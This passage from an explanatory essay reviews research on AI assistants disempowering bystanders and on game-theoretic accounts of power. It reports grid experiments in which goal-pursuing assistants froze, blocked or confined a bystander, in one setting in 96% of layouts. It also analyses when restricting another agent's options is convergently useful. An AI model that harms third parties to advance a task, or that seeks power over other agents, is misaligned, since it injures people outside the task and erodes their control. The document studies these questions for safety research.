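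They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

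The difference between the two kinds of training was statistically significant only for the two most capable assistants. An assistant that pursued the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with its work. The assistants that maximised empowerment assumed that the bystander would move at random when they calculated the user's prospects, so they had less reason to prevent its movements.

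Other assistants harmed the bystander less directly. Some pushed a box towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull it back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Others built a narrow passage out of boxes and stayed in it. In one layout the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user.

This last case counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random. That assistant will sometimes free the bystander, so the trained assistant looks harmful by comparison. If the baseline were an assistant that does nothing, we would measure no loss for the bystander.

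The percentages count every layout with a loss, however small. If training had made bystanders better off as often as worse off, about half of the layouts would still show a loss, so rates between 43% and 61% are weak evidence that assistants generally disempower bystanders. The 96% rate is much harder to explain this way. The calculation also departs from the definition, which accounts for how the assistant will respond to the bystander. The procedure for estimating empowerment instead has everyone move at random for the three steps, so it measures the position the assistant has put the bystander in and could miss an assistant that blocks a path only when the bystander tries to use it.

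Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when disempowerment occurs. Suppose the assistant chooses actions that help the user and harm the bystander more often than the random assistant does, by a total of η over the run. If each such action harms the bystander by at least δ, and everything else the assistant does benefits the bystander by at most ε, then the bystander is disempowered whenever ηδ is greater than ε. The theorem does little more than compare the bystander's losses with its gains, and it doesn't establish which assistants will choose such actions.

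An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. Switching to the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the others. The user reached fewer goals and the bystander reached more. The researchers chose to weight the two people equally, and they say that nothing in the situation determines the right weights.

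### When weakening others is useful

Tarsney ends his paper by asking when disempowering other agents is itself useful for most final goals, and he leaves the question open. His example of friends choosing a pizza shows that many people can have absolute power at once, since each friend would give in to the others. But he thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. One agent then has the power to get an outcome only if the others can't prevent it.

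For guaranteed values, we can make this exact. Let *u* be a utility function with values between 0 and 1, and let 1 − *u* be its opposite, which ranks every lottery the other way round. Von Neumann's theorem implies that in any finite game between two agents,

A's guaranteed value for *u* + B's guaranteed value for 1 − *u* = 1.

In the gate example, A can guarantee *x* with probability 1/3 by playing Shut, and B can guarantee avoiding *x* with probability 2/3. If A loses the option of Shut, A's guarantee falls to 0 and B's rises to 1. Whatever the two agents want, when A becomes better able to guarantee something, B's ability to guarantee the opposite falls by the same amount. The two agents' average guaranteed values also add up to 1 if the prior over goals makes *u* and 1 − *u* equally likely, as the uniform prior does. In the gate example, A averages about 0.51 and B about 0.49.

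This doesn't apply to the friends because their power depends on one another's deference, which none of them can guarantee. B also may not mind losing power, since it may not want to avoid *x*. A sum that always equals 1 therefore doesn't imply that A and B are in conflict.

It also doesn't follow that A benefits from weakening B. Stavrianos's theorem gives A no motive to do so, because A's own POWER stays the same when A changes its play to lower B's. The experiments come closer to Tarsney's question, with examples of agents that gain from confining someone whose goals are unrelated to theirs, or from freezing someone who is in the way. But in the maze the goals include random preferences about the other agent's position, and on the grid the harm depends on how the researchers trained the assistant.

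Suppose that in the gate example A knows nothing about B's goals, so that every ranking of the three outcomes by B is equally likely, whatever A wants. From A's point of view, each outcome then has probability 1/3, whether A plays Open and B picks or A plays Shut and the outcome is drawn at random. A is therefore indifferent between leaving B with absolute power and leaving B with none, which suggests that merely destroying B's power isn't useful for most goals. A would prefer Open if B were even slightly more likely to share A's favourite, and equally likely to want either of the others. A would prefer Shut if B tended to want what A likes least.

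The result is different if A can choose which outcome to rule out. Let A's utilities be 1, *m* and 0. Open gives A an expected utility of (1 + *m*)/3. If A rules out its least favourite outcome, B picks each of the other two with probability 1/2, and A's expected utility rises to (1 + *m*)/2. Every A with any preferences is better off restricting B, so in Tarsney's terms this move is absolutely convergent. If A can rule out two outcomes, it can guarantee its favourite, and has in effect taken over B's absolute power. Weakening B helps A here because A controls which outcomes remain. The gain from ruling out one outcome is (1 + *m*)/6, which is at most 1/3 of the difference between A's best and worst outcomes, so A would leave B alone if B could retaliate by reducing A's utility by more than that.
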